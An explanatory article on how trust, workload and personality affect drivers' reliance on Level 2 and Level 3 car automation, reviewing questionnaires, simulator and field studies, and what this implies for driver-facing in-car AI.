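# How personality, workload and trust shape the way drivers use automated vehicles, and what this means for in-car AI

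## The driver's job in a partly automated car

A partly automated car can steer, brake and accelerate on its own for long stretches of road, but it still needs a person behind the wheel to supervise it and take over when the software cannot handle a situation. People do this job very differently. Some stop watching after a few uneventful weeks, while others keep their hands close to the controls for years. Psychologists and engineers want to know which of these differences a carmaker could detect in advance, and whether the car's software should adapt to each driver.

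The driver's job depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, published by the standards body SAE (2022), runs from Level 0, where the car offers only warnings and momentary help such as emergency braking, to Level 5, where the car drives everywhere in all conditions. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. SAE's example is lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle in front. SAE still counts the person in the seat as the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

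At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as a system that drives while the human stays available. Level 4 is the first level at which the car can do without a human driver, but only within a limited service area.

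### One motorway trip

The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for noticing when the automation makes a mistake. For example, a driver might join the motorway by hand, settle into a lane at 120 km/h and switch on the system. For forty minutes the car keeps its lane and its distance without trouble. Then it reaches roadworks, where temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones, and it follows the wrong pair. No alarm sounds, because the software has not detected a problem. At that speed the car covers 33 metres every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to look up and understand the situation has travelled 67 metres before touching the wheel.

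On the same trip in a Level 3 car, the driver probably still has to drive or supervise while traffic flows freely at 120 km/h, since most Level 3 systems so far work only at lower speeds. When a queue forms, the car takes over the whole driving task and the driver can read email. Engineers call the conditions in which this is allowed the operational design domain, a term used in *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond to automated evasive manoeuvres. When the queue clears, the car leaves that domain and prompts the driver to resume driving.

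A takeover occurs whenever the driver resumes control, whether or not the car issues a request. A Level 3 driver gets a request but may have been absorbed in something else for half an hour. A Level 2 driver may get no request, so the design works only if the driver is already watching the road.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Level 2 automation is now common. In China, 70.5% of new passenger vehicles had it as of July 2026, and 34.2% had Navigate on Autopilot, a more capable form that also follows a navigation route, according to Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

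Mercedes-Benz and BMW have dropped Level 3 automation from some revised models. Mercedes offered the first Level 3 system in the United States, Drive Pilot, but only up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and only in California and Nevada, as the trade publication WardsAuto reports. The company left it out of the revised S-Class. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* attributes this partly to cost, since few customers would pay thousands extra for a system that worked only up to 95 km/h, had many restrictions and could require their attention again within a few seconds. Mercedes has also dropped it from the revised EQS, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a reposted story on a Chinese news portal. BMW has left Level 3 out of its facelifted 7 Series, and Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that the company cites weak demand but is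 continuing development.

Mercedes now promotes MB.Drive Assist Pro as "Level 2++", a level that does not exist on SAE's scale. The system, which launched first in China, can take the car through city traffic from start to destination. DeMattia notes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the driver must still pay attention and keep hands on the wheel. A separate motorway function, due in spring 2027, will drop the hands-on-wheel requirement on approved roads at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) and will change lanes, overtake and take exits.

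Tesla calls its supervised system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, but in Europe it changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old one misleading, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. General Motors plans to offer a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

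The main Level 3 activity is trials in China. China Daily's *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* describes two approved models, a Changan limited to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on certain Beijing expressways. Thirty of the Arcfox cars had covered more than 150,000 kilometres by mid-October 2026, according to Xinhua. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports a higher speed for the carmaker BYD, but the permit is for testing, not for a car on sale to the public.

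The ordinary owner of an automated car in late 2026 is a supervisor. Supervised systems handle more than they used to, including junctions and lane changes, so they go longer without needing the driver's help.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists described the problem with this arrangement long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators watched for faults. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. A designer who considers people unreliable and wants them out of the system therefore still depends on them for the tasks that are too hard to automate.

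Bainbridge explained that taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the sense of timing and of how strongly to act. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect like a novice, making the process swing around its target. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, while the driver at the roadworks has a second or two. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

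People are bad at watching for long periods when little happens. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The motorist in the example had been watching for longer than that when the roadworks came into view. Plant managers tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A car that checks only for a hand on the wheel has the same problem, because a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention to the road.

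Automation can also correct for a developing fault so smoothly that nobody notices the trend until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that human. Private motorists seldom get the simulator training that a plant can give its operators.

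Bainbridge reasoned mostly from process control, with some examples from aircraft. The half-hour figure may not apply exactly to driving, because a moving scene holds a driver's attention better than a row of steady dials. But the car is a harder case in one respect, because Level 2 relies on a human to respond to failures that unfold within a few seconds. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response would do for such failures, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

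Defenders of partial automation reply that it also prevents accidents. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* gives the example of a system that keeps the car in its lane and maintains its following distance in poor visibility or congestion, when a driver has too much to handle. Crash records and field studies are needed to determine whether this benefit outweighs the lapses in attention.

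### Out of the loop

Human factors researchers describe the problem facing a driver who supervises automation as being out of the loop. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* defines this as a temporary disengagement from two loops, control and monitoring. In the control loop, the driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel and sees the result. In the monitoring loop, the driver keeps checking the road and the automation against what should be happening. Level 2 automation deliberately takes the driver out of the control loop but depends on the driver to stay in the monitoring loop.

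Drivers monitor the road less well when the car steers, in part because steering and monitoring both depend on where they look. In manual driving, people look where they are about to steer, and their gaze guides their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this coupling breaks down once the car does the steering. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle, either in manual driving or after a period of automatic steering. Those with automatic steering looked far ahead more often, and when they took over, they swerved further sideways and came closer to a collision. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* collects similar findings that in hands-off Level 2 driving, drivers' gaze scatters, they look less at the centre of the road, and they glance less often at the places where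 danger is likely.

Drivers can also stop paying attention while still looking at the road. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link the out-of-the-loop problem to mind wandering, in which thoughts drift to matters unrelated to the task. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, point to monotony, since supervising the car on a motorway requires so little of drivers that they become less ready to respond.

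Drivers can be less steady after taking back control even when they choose the moment and face no emergency. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* compared overtaking in manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation, with drivers deciding when to take control. Under partial automation, they waited a second longer before changing lanes than in manual driving, but this was not long enough, and their speed and road position remained more variable throughout the manoeuvre. The same drivers appeared to enjoy both automated systems, so enjoyment does not show that a driver is still in the loop.

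### Two drivers

Some drivers fall further out of the loop than others, and some refuse to disengage at all. Reliance is what a person does with the automation, which includes switching it on, watching it less and waiting before intervening.

Marta, a hypothetical driver, has commuted in a Level 2 car for three months without the car making an error. She now answers messages on the motorway, looking up every ten seconds or so, and at roadworks she waits to see whether the car will handle them. She shows both over-reliance, which means relying on the automation where it may fail, and complacency, which means checking it less often than its failure rate warrants.

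Peter bought the car for long journeys but hardly uses the system. In a slow queue on a clear day, the conditions it handles best, he switches it off, or leaves it on and brakes before it can. Because of this under-reliance, he arrives more tired than he needs to be and gets none of the protection he paid for. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer.

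Both labels describe more than behaviour. If Peter switches the system off just before the roadworks, he shows good judgement, because the system does fail there. The usual explanation for both drivers is trust, roughly the attitude that the system will help when something is at stake. However, two people with equal trust may still behave differently.

### Software that faces the driver

A car that could tell Marta from Peter might warn one sooner and reassure the other. This would require driver-facing AI, the software in a car that observes, informs, warns or talks to the driver, as opposed to the software that drives. The most familiar example is the driver monitoring system, usually a camera with software that judges whether the driver is paying attention. From July 2027, China will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

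Conversational assistants are a newer form of in-car AI. The revised S-Class has one based on large language models, with an animated avatar. Heise reports that Mercedes intends the avatar to create a "strengthened emotional bond". Although the assistant doesn't steer the car, it could change how the driver feels about the automated steering, and so how closely the driver watches it.

Such software can learn about a person's states and traits. A state, such as drowsiness, irritation or a wandering mind, changes within minutes or hours. A trait is a lasting characteristic, such as a general tendency to worry. Peter may brake early today because he slept badly, or because he is a cautious driver who always brakes early. A camera can detect drowsiness from the eyelids as it develops, but to establish a trait, researchers generally use a questionnaire or observe the person on many occasions.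 If an interface mistakes a temporary state for a trait, it will keep treating Peter as nervous after he has caught up on his sleep.

### Reading the numbers

Claims that a trait "predicts" reliance rest on a few statistics. In an imaginary study that illustrates them, a researcher gives 100 drivers a trust questionnaire and then records the share of a Level 2 trip that each driver spends looking away from the road.

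The correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores move together. The researcher first restates every score as a number of standard deviations above or below the group average, the standard deviation being the typical distance of scores from that average. For each driver the researcher multiplies the two restated scores, and r is the average of these products:

r = (1/n) Σ z(trust) × z(looking away)

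The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. If r between trust in the automation and looking away from the road is 0.30, drivers with more trust tend to look away more, with many exceptions.

Squaring r gives the share of variance (the standard deviation squared) that is statistically explained. Here r² is 0.09, so differences in trust account for 9% of the variance in looking away, though this doesn't establish that trust causes it. The questionnaire helps very little in judging a particular driver. If the standard deviation of looking away is 10 percentage points, using the questionnaire reduces the typical error of a guess from 10 points to about 9.5.

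Trust may also be standing in for something else. Suppose that experience with the system correlates 0.30 with looking away and 0.50 with trust. A regression, which estimates the contribution of several predictors at once, then gives trust a standardised coefficient, β, of

β = (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.20

Among drivers with equal experience, one standard deviation more trust goes with 0.20 standard deviations more looking away, or 2 percentage points.

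Finally, 100 drivers are only a sample, so the true correlation may differ from the one measured. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. For an r of 0.30 from 100 drivers, it runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, so the relation could be anywhere from faint to fairly strong. With only 25 drivers and the same r, the interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.62, and the study could not rule out that trusting drivers look away less.

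## What trust in automation is and how it is measured

What researchers ask drivers about trust depends on how they define it. Most work on automated cars uses the definition from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which treats trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine that acts on someone's behalf. A driver would not need trust if they had nothing to lose or knew exactly what the car would do next.

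### Trust, reliance, perceived safety and acceptance

Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See sorted these meanings using a theory by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Marta, the commuter who answers messages on the motorway, believes that her car reads temporary lane markings correctly. Her trust is the favourable attitude based on this belief. She intends to leave the system on at the next roadworks, and her reliance is the act of doing so without looking up.

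Trust is an attitude, and other factors also affect whether a driver uses the automation. Lee and See mention workload, self-confidence, lack of time to switch the automation on, and whether switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A driver who trusts the system completely may still steer by hand for the last two kilometres before an exit, and one who distrusts it may leave it on because a child is crying in the back. Recording only when drivers press the button would therefore give a misleading measure of trust in both cases.

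Lee and See use the terms misuse and disuse for failures that correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance on automation. Their examples come from outside driving. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

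Trust also differs from perceived safety and from acceptance, although Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that researchers often blur these terms. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels during the drive. Because Peter watches the system closely and brakes before the car can, he may feel quite safe even though he distrusts it. Acceptance is the willingness to have and use a technology. A driver can trust lane centring and still refuse to pay for it. *Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025), which is about a disconnect between the trust people report and the choices they make, notes that the well-known link between trust and the intention to use autonomous vehicles rests mainly on surveys.

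### Three layers, and where personality fits

Hoff and Bashir proposed in 2015 that trust has three layers, which Walker and colleagues apply to cars. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, and it varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust applies to one situation at one time, such as an overtaking manoeuvre in the rain, and depends partly on how confident the driver feels at that moment. Learned trust comes from what the driver knows about a particular system. Some of it forms before the first drive, from advertisements, the manual and friends, and the rest builds up during use.

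Learned trust can settle quickly. In a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues, 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control used it on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system no longer included limitations that they had read about in the manual but never encountered on the road. Three uneventful months could therefore raise Marta's trust without making it more accurate. Walker and colleagues would measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has encountered, so someone who has driven 10,000 kilometres of straight motorway would still count as a beginner.

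Personality traits most plausibly affect dispositional trust, since both are lasting. They may also affect learned trust indirectly, because an anxious driver and a relaxed one can interpret the same twitch of the steering wheel differently. But traits hardly change from year to year, so they cannot explain why trust rises and falls within one trip. Personality probably matters most before the first drive and less as the driver gains experience.

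The layers are harder to separate in practice. Walker and colleagues consider the distinction between situational and learned trust too vague, because drivers learn from every situation. They prefer to distinguish the expectations drivers have before using the car from the adjustments they make while using it. A driver's rating of "I trust the system" can be based mostly on temperament and hearsay when the car is new, and mostly on experience six months later.

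### Calibration

Two more hypothetical drivers, Ines and Tom, commute in Level 2 cars of different makes. Both score 5.5 out of 7 on the same trust questionnaire, and both think their car will steer correctly through 99 of every 100 sets of roadworks. Ines is right, but Tom's car has a poorer camera and manages only 90. If each drives through 100 sets of roadworks in a year, both expect one failure, but Tom gets about ten.

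Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do, so Ines's trust is well calibrated and Tom's is not. Lee and See call trust like Tom's overtrust, because it exceeds the car's capabilities. If his car had failed only once in 10,000 roadworks, the same answers would have counted as distrust. Even with well-calibrated trust, Ines must keep watching the road, because a Level 2 driver has to catch even the one failure in 100.

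Lee and See add that trust can also fit a system badly in its resolution or specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a software update brings Tom's car up to 99 and his score moves only from 5.5 to 5.6, his trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or moments. Tom may be right to trust the car's distance-keeping but wrong to trust its steering, and a single score for "the system" combines his trust in both.

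In real studies, nobody knows how many points on a seven-point scale correspond to 90% reliability. The example works only because Ines and Tom also said how many failures they expected. Walker and colleagues observe that researchers usually judge whether trust is well calibrated and seldom measure the calibration. They also argue that the consequences of poorly calibrated trust depend on the level of automation. At Level 2, overtrust can be dangerous, while in a Level 4 taxi, which needs no driver, the more likely problem is that people trust it too little and don't use it.

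### What the questionnaires capture

The questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, published in 2000, consists of 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive". Researchers commonly reverse the unfavourable ratings by subtracting each from 8, and then average all 12:

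score = [Σ favourable + Σ (8 − unfavourable)] / 12

Suppose Ines rates the favourable statements 6, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 37. She rates the unfavourable ones 2, 1, 2, 4 and 2, which become 6, 7, 6, 4 and 6 when reverse-scored and add up to 29. Her trust score is 66/12, or 5.5. Her 3 was for "I am familiar with the system". If that answer rises to 7 after a few months, her trust score rises to 5.83, even though only her familiarity with the car has changed.

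There are also problems with how the questionnaire was developed. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, expert reviewers point out that Jian and colleagues did not define trust. They tested single words, then turned them into statements that they may never have tested. The original paper contained no check of reliability or validity, and the questionnaire met 46% of the reviewers' criteria. Later users have partly filled this gap. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) cites a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to different items are related, with a maximum of 1. A high alpha means that the items have something in common, but it doesn't establish that this is trust.

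Researchers also disagree about what the unfavourable items measure. Some treat distrust as a separate dimension, so a person could score high on both trust and distrust. Others regard it as the low end of a single scale and think a second dimension appears only because people respond differently to negative wording. Walker and colleagues lean towards the single-scale view and cite supporting evidence from questionnaires on the general tendency to trust.

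Körber's 2019 questionnaire is broader, with 19 items. Six concern the system's competence and reliability, and four concern how well the driver understands and can predict it. The others cover familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, the person's general tendency to trust automation, and trust itself, which has only two items ("I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system"). Scoring these groups separately lets a researcher see whether a low score reflects bad experiences with this car or a lasting suspicion of machines, whereas averaging all 19 items mixes the two. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), the questionnaire met 62% of the database's criteria, and Körber added two items after completing the analysis. The reviewers also judged that the items do not capture trust as Körber defined it, which is a willingness to be vulnerable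 to the system's actions.

Both questionnaires measure trust in the system as a whole. In 2020, Holthausen and colleagues published a situational trust scale for automated driving, which measures trust in a particular scene, such as an overtaking manoeuvre the driver has just experienced. It can show that Tom trusts his car in a traffic jam but not at a junction. It reveals little about his general trust, and someone has to stop the drive or interrupt him each time he fills it in. A single question takes less time, but one answer cannot show which aspect of trust has changed, and researchers cannot check it for consistency with other answers from the same occasion.

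### What drivers' eyes, hands and reactions capture

Behaviour can be recorded without interrupting the drive, and the simplest candidate measure is how often drivers look at the road. The usual reasoning is that people check less on a machine they trust. Walker and colleagues report that Hergeth and colleagues, in a 2016 study of highly automated driving, compared this checking with answers to a single trust question and found a strong relationship. Glances can also show changes from second to second, which a questionnaire cannot. But looking away from the road is a form of reliance, and trust is only one of its possible causes. A driver may watch the road because the rules require it or because reading makes her sick, and may look away because her phone rang. Glances also don't show whether a driver's mind is wandering.

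Yu and colleagues proposed hand position as a measure of trust in 2021. In their study, drivers with low trust tended to keep a hand at the top of the steering wheel, while those with high trust kept one near the bottom. Recording hand position requires only a camera and a coding scheme, but habit and tired arms also affect where people put their hands.

Takeover timing is the delay between a failure, or the car's request, and the driver's response. It measures reliance when reliance can cause a crash. However, it requires a failure or request, so an uneventful hour produces no data. A slow response is also hard to interpret. One driver may wait because she expects the car to correct itself, while another hasn't seen the problem. Drowsiness, skill and the distance from hand to wheel also affect the delay.

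### How trust moves during a drive

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany used repeated questionnaires to track how much people trusted the car during an automated drive. In their first simulator experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. After each of seven overtaking manoeuvres, the researchers paused the simulation and gave participants a short German version of the Jian questionnaire. For 16 participants, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive. It sounded a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

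Among the 15 participants who had no malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 before the drive to 5.72 after the seventh manoeuvre. In the other group, trust dropped after the malfunction but had recovered by the next measurement. After the seventh manoeuvre, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

A second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of prior information. The researchers told half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also went through such a stop in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode. About half of each group then experienced a malfunction.

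| Drivers who experienced a malfunction | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust at next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, little information (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, full information (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell significantly among the drivers with little information but not among those with full information. Warning drivers about faults also did not clearly lower their initial trust. Before the main drive, average trust was 5.19 with full information and 5.33 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is some evidence that carmakers can be honest about faults without scaring customers off.

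The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers tested each group's dip in trust separately, with 11 and 12 drivers, and did not directly test whether one dip was larger than the other. The informed drivers had both read about the stop and rehearsed it, so either could have caused any difference between the groups. The questionnaire also had seven items just after the malfunction, but five at the previous and next measurements. In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.11 points at that moment even among drivers who had no malfunction, so the change of items may account for a little of the 0.63-point fall in the other group.

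Requests to take over had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, trust fell after one request and recovered, but after a second request, near the end, it kept falling in both groups. The malfunction was also mild, because the car detected the fault and brought itself to a safe stop. The findings may not apply to a Level 2 car that follows the wrong lane markings without warning the driver. The study also did not establish how much trust the simulated car deserved, so the recovery could reflect good calibration or a failure to learn from the fault.

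### Whether the measures agree

If questionnaires and behaviour both measured trust well, drivers with high questionnaire scores would also act as if they trusted the car. Petkac and colleagues tested this with 25 drivers in a simulator. Each driver experienced eight near misses at junctions and motorway merges, in which an experimenter in a linked simulator steered another vehicle towards the driver's car.

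The automation behaved identically for everyone, and only the instructions differed. The Level 2 group had to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brake and their eyes on the road. The Level 3 group was told that the car would do everything but that they should be ready to take over on request. The researchers coded hand position from 1 (hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top of the wheel), assuming that a higher hand position meant less trust.

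The Level 2 group averaged 3.60, clearly higher than the Level 3 group's 2.45. Yet the two groups gave similar answers on the Jian questionnaire (3.56 and 3.70) and did not differ significantly on another trust scale. Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour can reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires do not capture, perhaps because drivers answer after the drive, when their memory of the danger has faded.

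A simpler explanation for the difference in hand position between the groups is that the researchers had told one group to keep their hands on the wheel, and they did. The difference is therefore poor evidence about trust.

The comparison of individual drivers is more relevant, and it showed almost no relation between the two kinds of measure. Apart from one result, the correlations between hand position and the questionnaire scores ranged from −0.38 to 0.16, and none was significant. The exception was in the Level 3 group, where drivers who reported more distrust kept their hands lower (r = −0.65), the opposite of the expected direction. But if each correlation is based on about a dozen drivers, as the separate figure for the Level 3 group suggests, only values beyond roughly ±0.57 would be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. The one odd result may also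 be due to chance, since many correlations were tested.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) collected more data on each driver in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should remain in control of, and responsible for, what an automated system does. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each made eight automated drives of under two minutes. The driver and automation steered together through forces on the wheel in half of the drives, while in the rest the automation gave way whenever the driver pushed hard enough.

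Every automated drive contained a silent failure, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist and the driver had to prevent the crash. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including one each on trust, safety and whether they had enough control.

George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between the ratings and recorded behaviour, and the data confirmed one: the more driver and automation pushed against each other on the wheel, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions (β = −0.34). Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control (β = 0.24), so a driver's sense of control was no guide to how promptly that driver would act. Steering together produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control, which doesn't fit with complacency as the explanation. George and colleagues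 suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control.

Trust was a side question in this study. The number of times drivers took over had no detectable relation to any rating, including trust. Drivers who strayed further from the automation's planned path reported more trust (β = 0.24), which is odd if trust means leaving the steering to the car. George and colleagues rightly treat this as a lead for future work, because seven ratings and nine behavioural measures make 63 possible pairs, about three of which would look significant by chance.

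These two studies are compatible with the strong relationship that Hergeth and colleagues found, because trust can show in behaviour only where drivers have a choice. Petkac and colleagues' instructions largely determined where the Level 2 drivers put their hands, and George and colleagues' participants had been warned of collisions and had to steer around traffic throughout. A trust score may well predict behaviour better on a quiet motorway, where drivers are freer to look where they like. A study could test this conjecture by varying the drivers' freedom while keeping the car the same.

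### What a questionnaire score supports

A single trust score of 5.5 suggests that the driver viewed the system favourably when answering, and more favourably than someone who scored 4 on the same questionnaire about the same car. If the driver's score is different a month later, their view has probably changed too, unless familiarity or a different set of items caused the difference. Scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable.

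A trust score doesn't show how a driver came to trust or distrust the car. Researchers who want to know whether personality matters need to measure the general tendency to trust automation separately, preferably before the first drive. The score also doesn't show whether the driver trusts the car too much, because judging that requires knowing how often the car fails on the roads where that person uses it.

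The score is even weaker as a predictor of what a particular driver will do. It may help to predict how a large group divides its attention, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it to predict which driver will react late. If a carmaker relaxed its warnings for everyone who scored above 5, it would relax them for Tom, whose car misreads ten sets of roadworks a year.

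## Relying too much and relying too little in real cars

Over-reliance and under-reliance correspond roughly to what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Neither term implies bad intent, so an operator who sincerely believes a machine needs no watching still misuses it. Crash investigators often reserve "misuse" for deliberate acts such as texting, so over-reliance and under-reliance are the clearer terms.

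### What counts as over-reliance

A driver who switches on lane centring on a winding country road that the system cannot handle is relying on it too much, even if she keeps her eyes on the road. Complacency is narrower and concerns only how often she checks. Looking up every ten seconds might be enough with a machine whose faults take minutes to matter, but it is far too seldom in a car that can leave its lane in two seconds.

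Drivers also eat and handle their phones when they steer by hand, so these distractions suggest over-reliance only when drivers do more of them, or for longer, because the car is steering.

A driver may also be wrong about what the car is doing. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's supervised system for years before crashing into oncoming traffic. At a press conference in August 2026, he said he had wrongly assumed the system was on when he bent down to pick up his phone, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which draws on the New York Times and Business Insider. That mistake explains why nobody was steering. He also said he had "zero worries" at 20 mph on Autopilot. This trust probably explains why he was willing to bend down.

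A driver who avoids a crash may still be relying too much on the automation. Suppose Marta, the commuter who answers messages on the motorway, looks down for two seconds, looks up to see brake lights and stops in time. A simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens suggests how little time she may have had to spare. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes it in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Drivers steered by hand and sometimes looked at something inside the car. Occasionally, as they looked up, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they needed 2 seconds, which left half a second rather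 than a full second to avoid the hazard, and they crashed more often. Marta had more time than that to react, but the same habit could lead to a crash on a day when she has less.

The opposite case is a driver who watches his car approach a stationary one and does nothing. He may be waiting for the automation to brake, his mind may have wandered, or he may not have recognised that the car ahead is standing still, because drivers don't expect to find one parked in a motorway lane. Laboratory studies cited by the NTSB show how much expectation matters. When half of the video clips contained a hazard, viewers needed less than half a second of footage to spot hazards with 80% accuracy. When only 1% did, viewers who saw brief clips missed 57% of the hazards. Only waiting for the automation is clearly over-reliance, but a camera on the driver's eyes would record the same forward gaze in all three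 cases.

### A month with the same car

The best-known field evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent each of 29 Boston-area commuters a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that drivers are meant to use with a hand on the wheel.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, measured how much time the drivers spent on visual-manual activities, such as handling a phone, pressing buttons, eating, grooming or reaching for things. Analysts coded these activities from video. The results cover almost 139 hours of driving on motorways and similar roads at speeds above 25 mph (40 km/h).

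Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, though the researchers had not asked them to. After the first update, the cars steered through more stretches of road without the steering assistance cutting out. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers therefore split the drivers into three groups: A drove before the updates, B between them and C after both. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on visual-manual activities, with total hours of Pilot Assist use in brackets.

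| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% (1.6 h) | 16.8% | 18.8% (1.0 h) |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% (2.4 h) | 9.6% | 24.7% (0.6 h) |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% (18.0 h) | 18.7% | 33.7% (7.9 h) |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and did other activities less with Pilot Assist on than when they drove by hand. By the second fortnight, the share of Pilot Assist time they spent on these activities had more than tripled. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on them from the start.

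Some of these figures rest on very little driving. The ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total during the second fortnight, so their 24.7% amounts to nine minutes. They spent nearly all of those nine minutes eating, grooming and the like, and none manipulating a phone.

Reagan and colleagues compared the odds of distraction, meaning the time spent on other activities divided by the remaining time. Over the month, group A's odds with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 11.2, which narrowly includes no change. Group B's rose by a factor of 4.4 (1.2 to 15.8), and group C's hardly changed. The intervals are wide partly because each group had at most ten drivers, whose behavior varied. In group C, one driver who often steered with a leg accounted for 87% of the hands-free driving with adaptive cruise control alone in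 the second fortnight.

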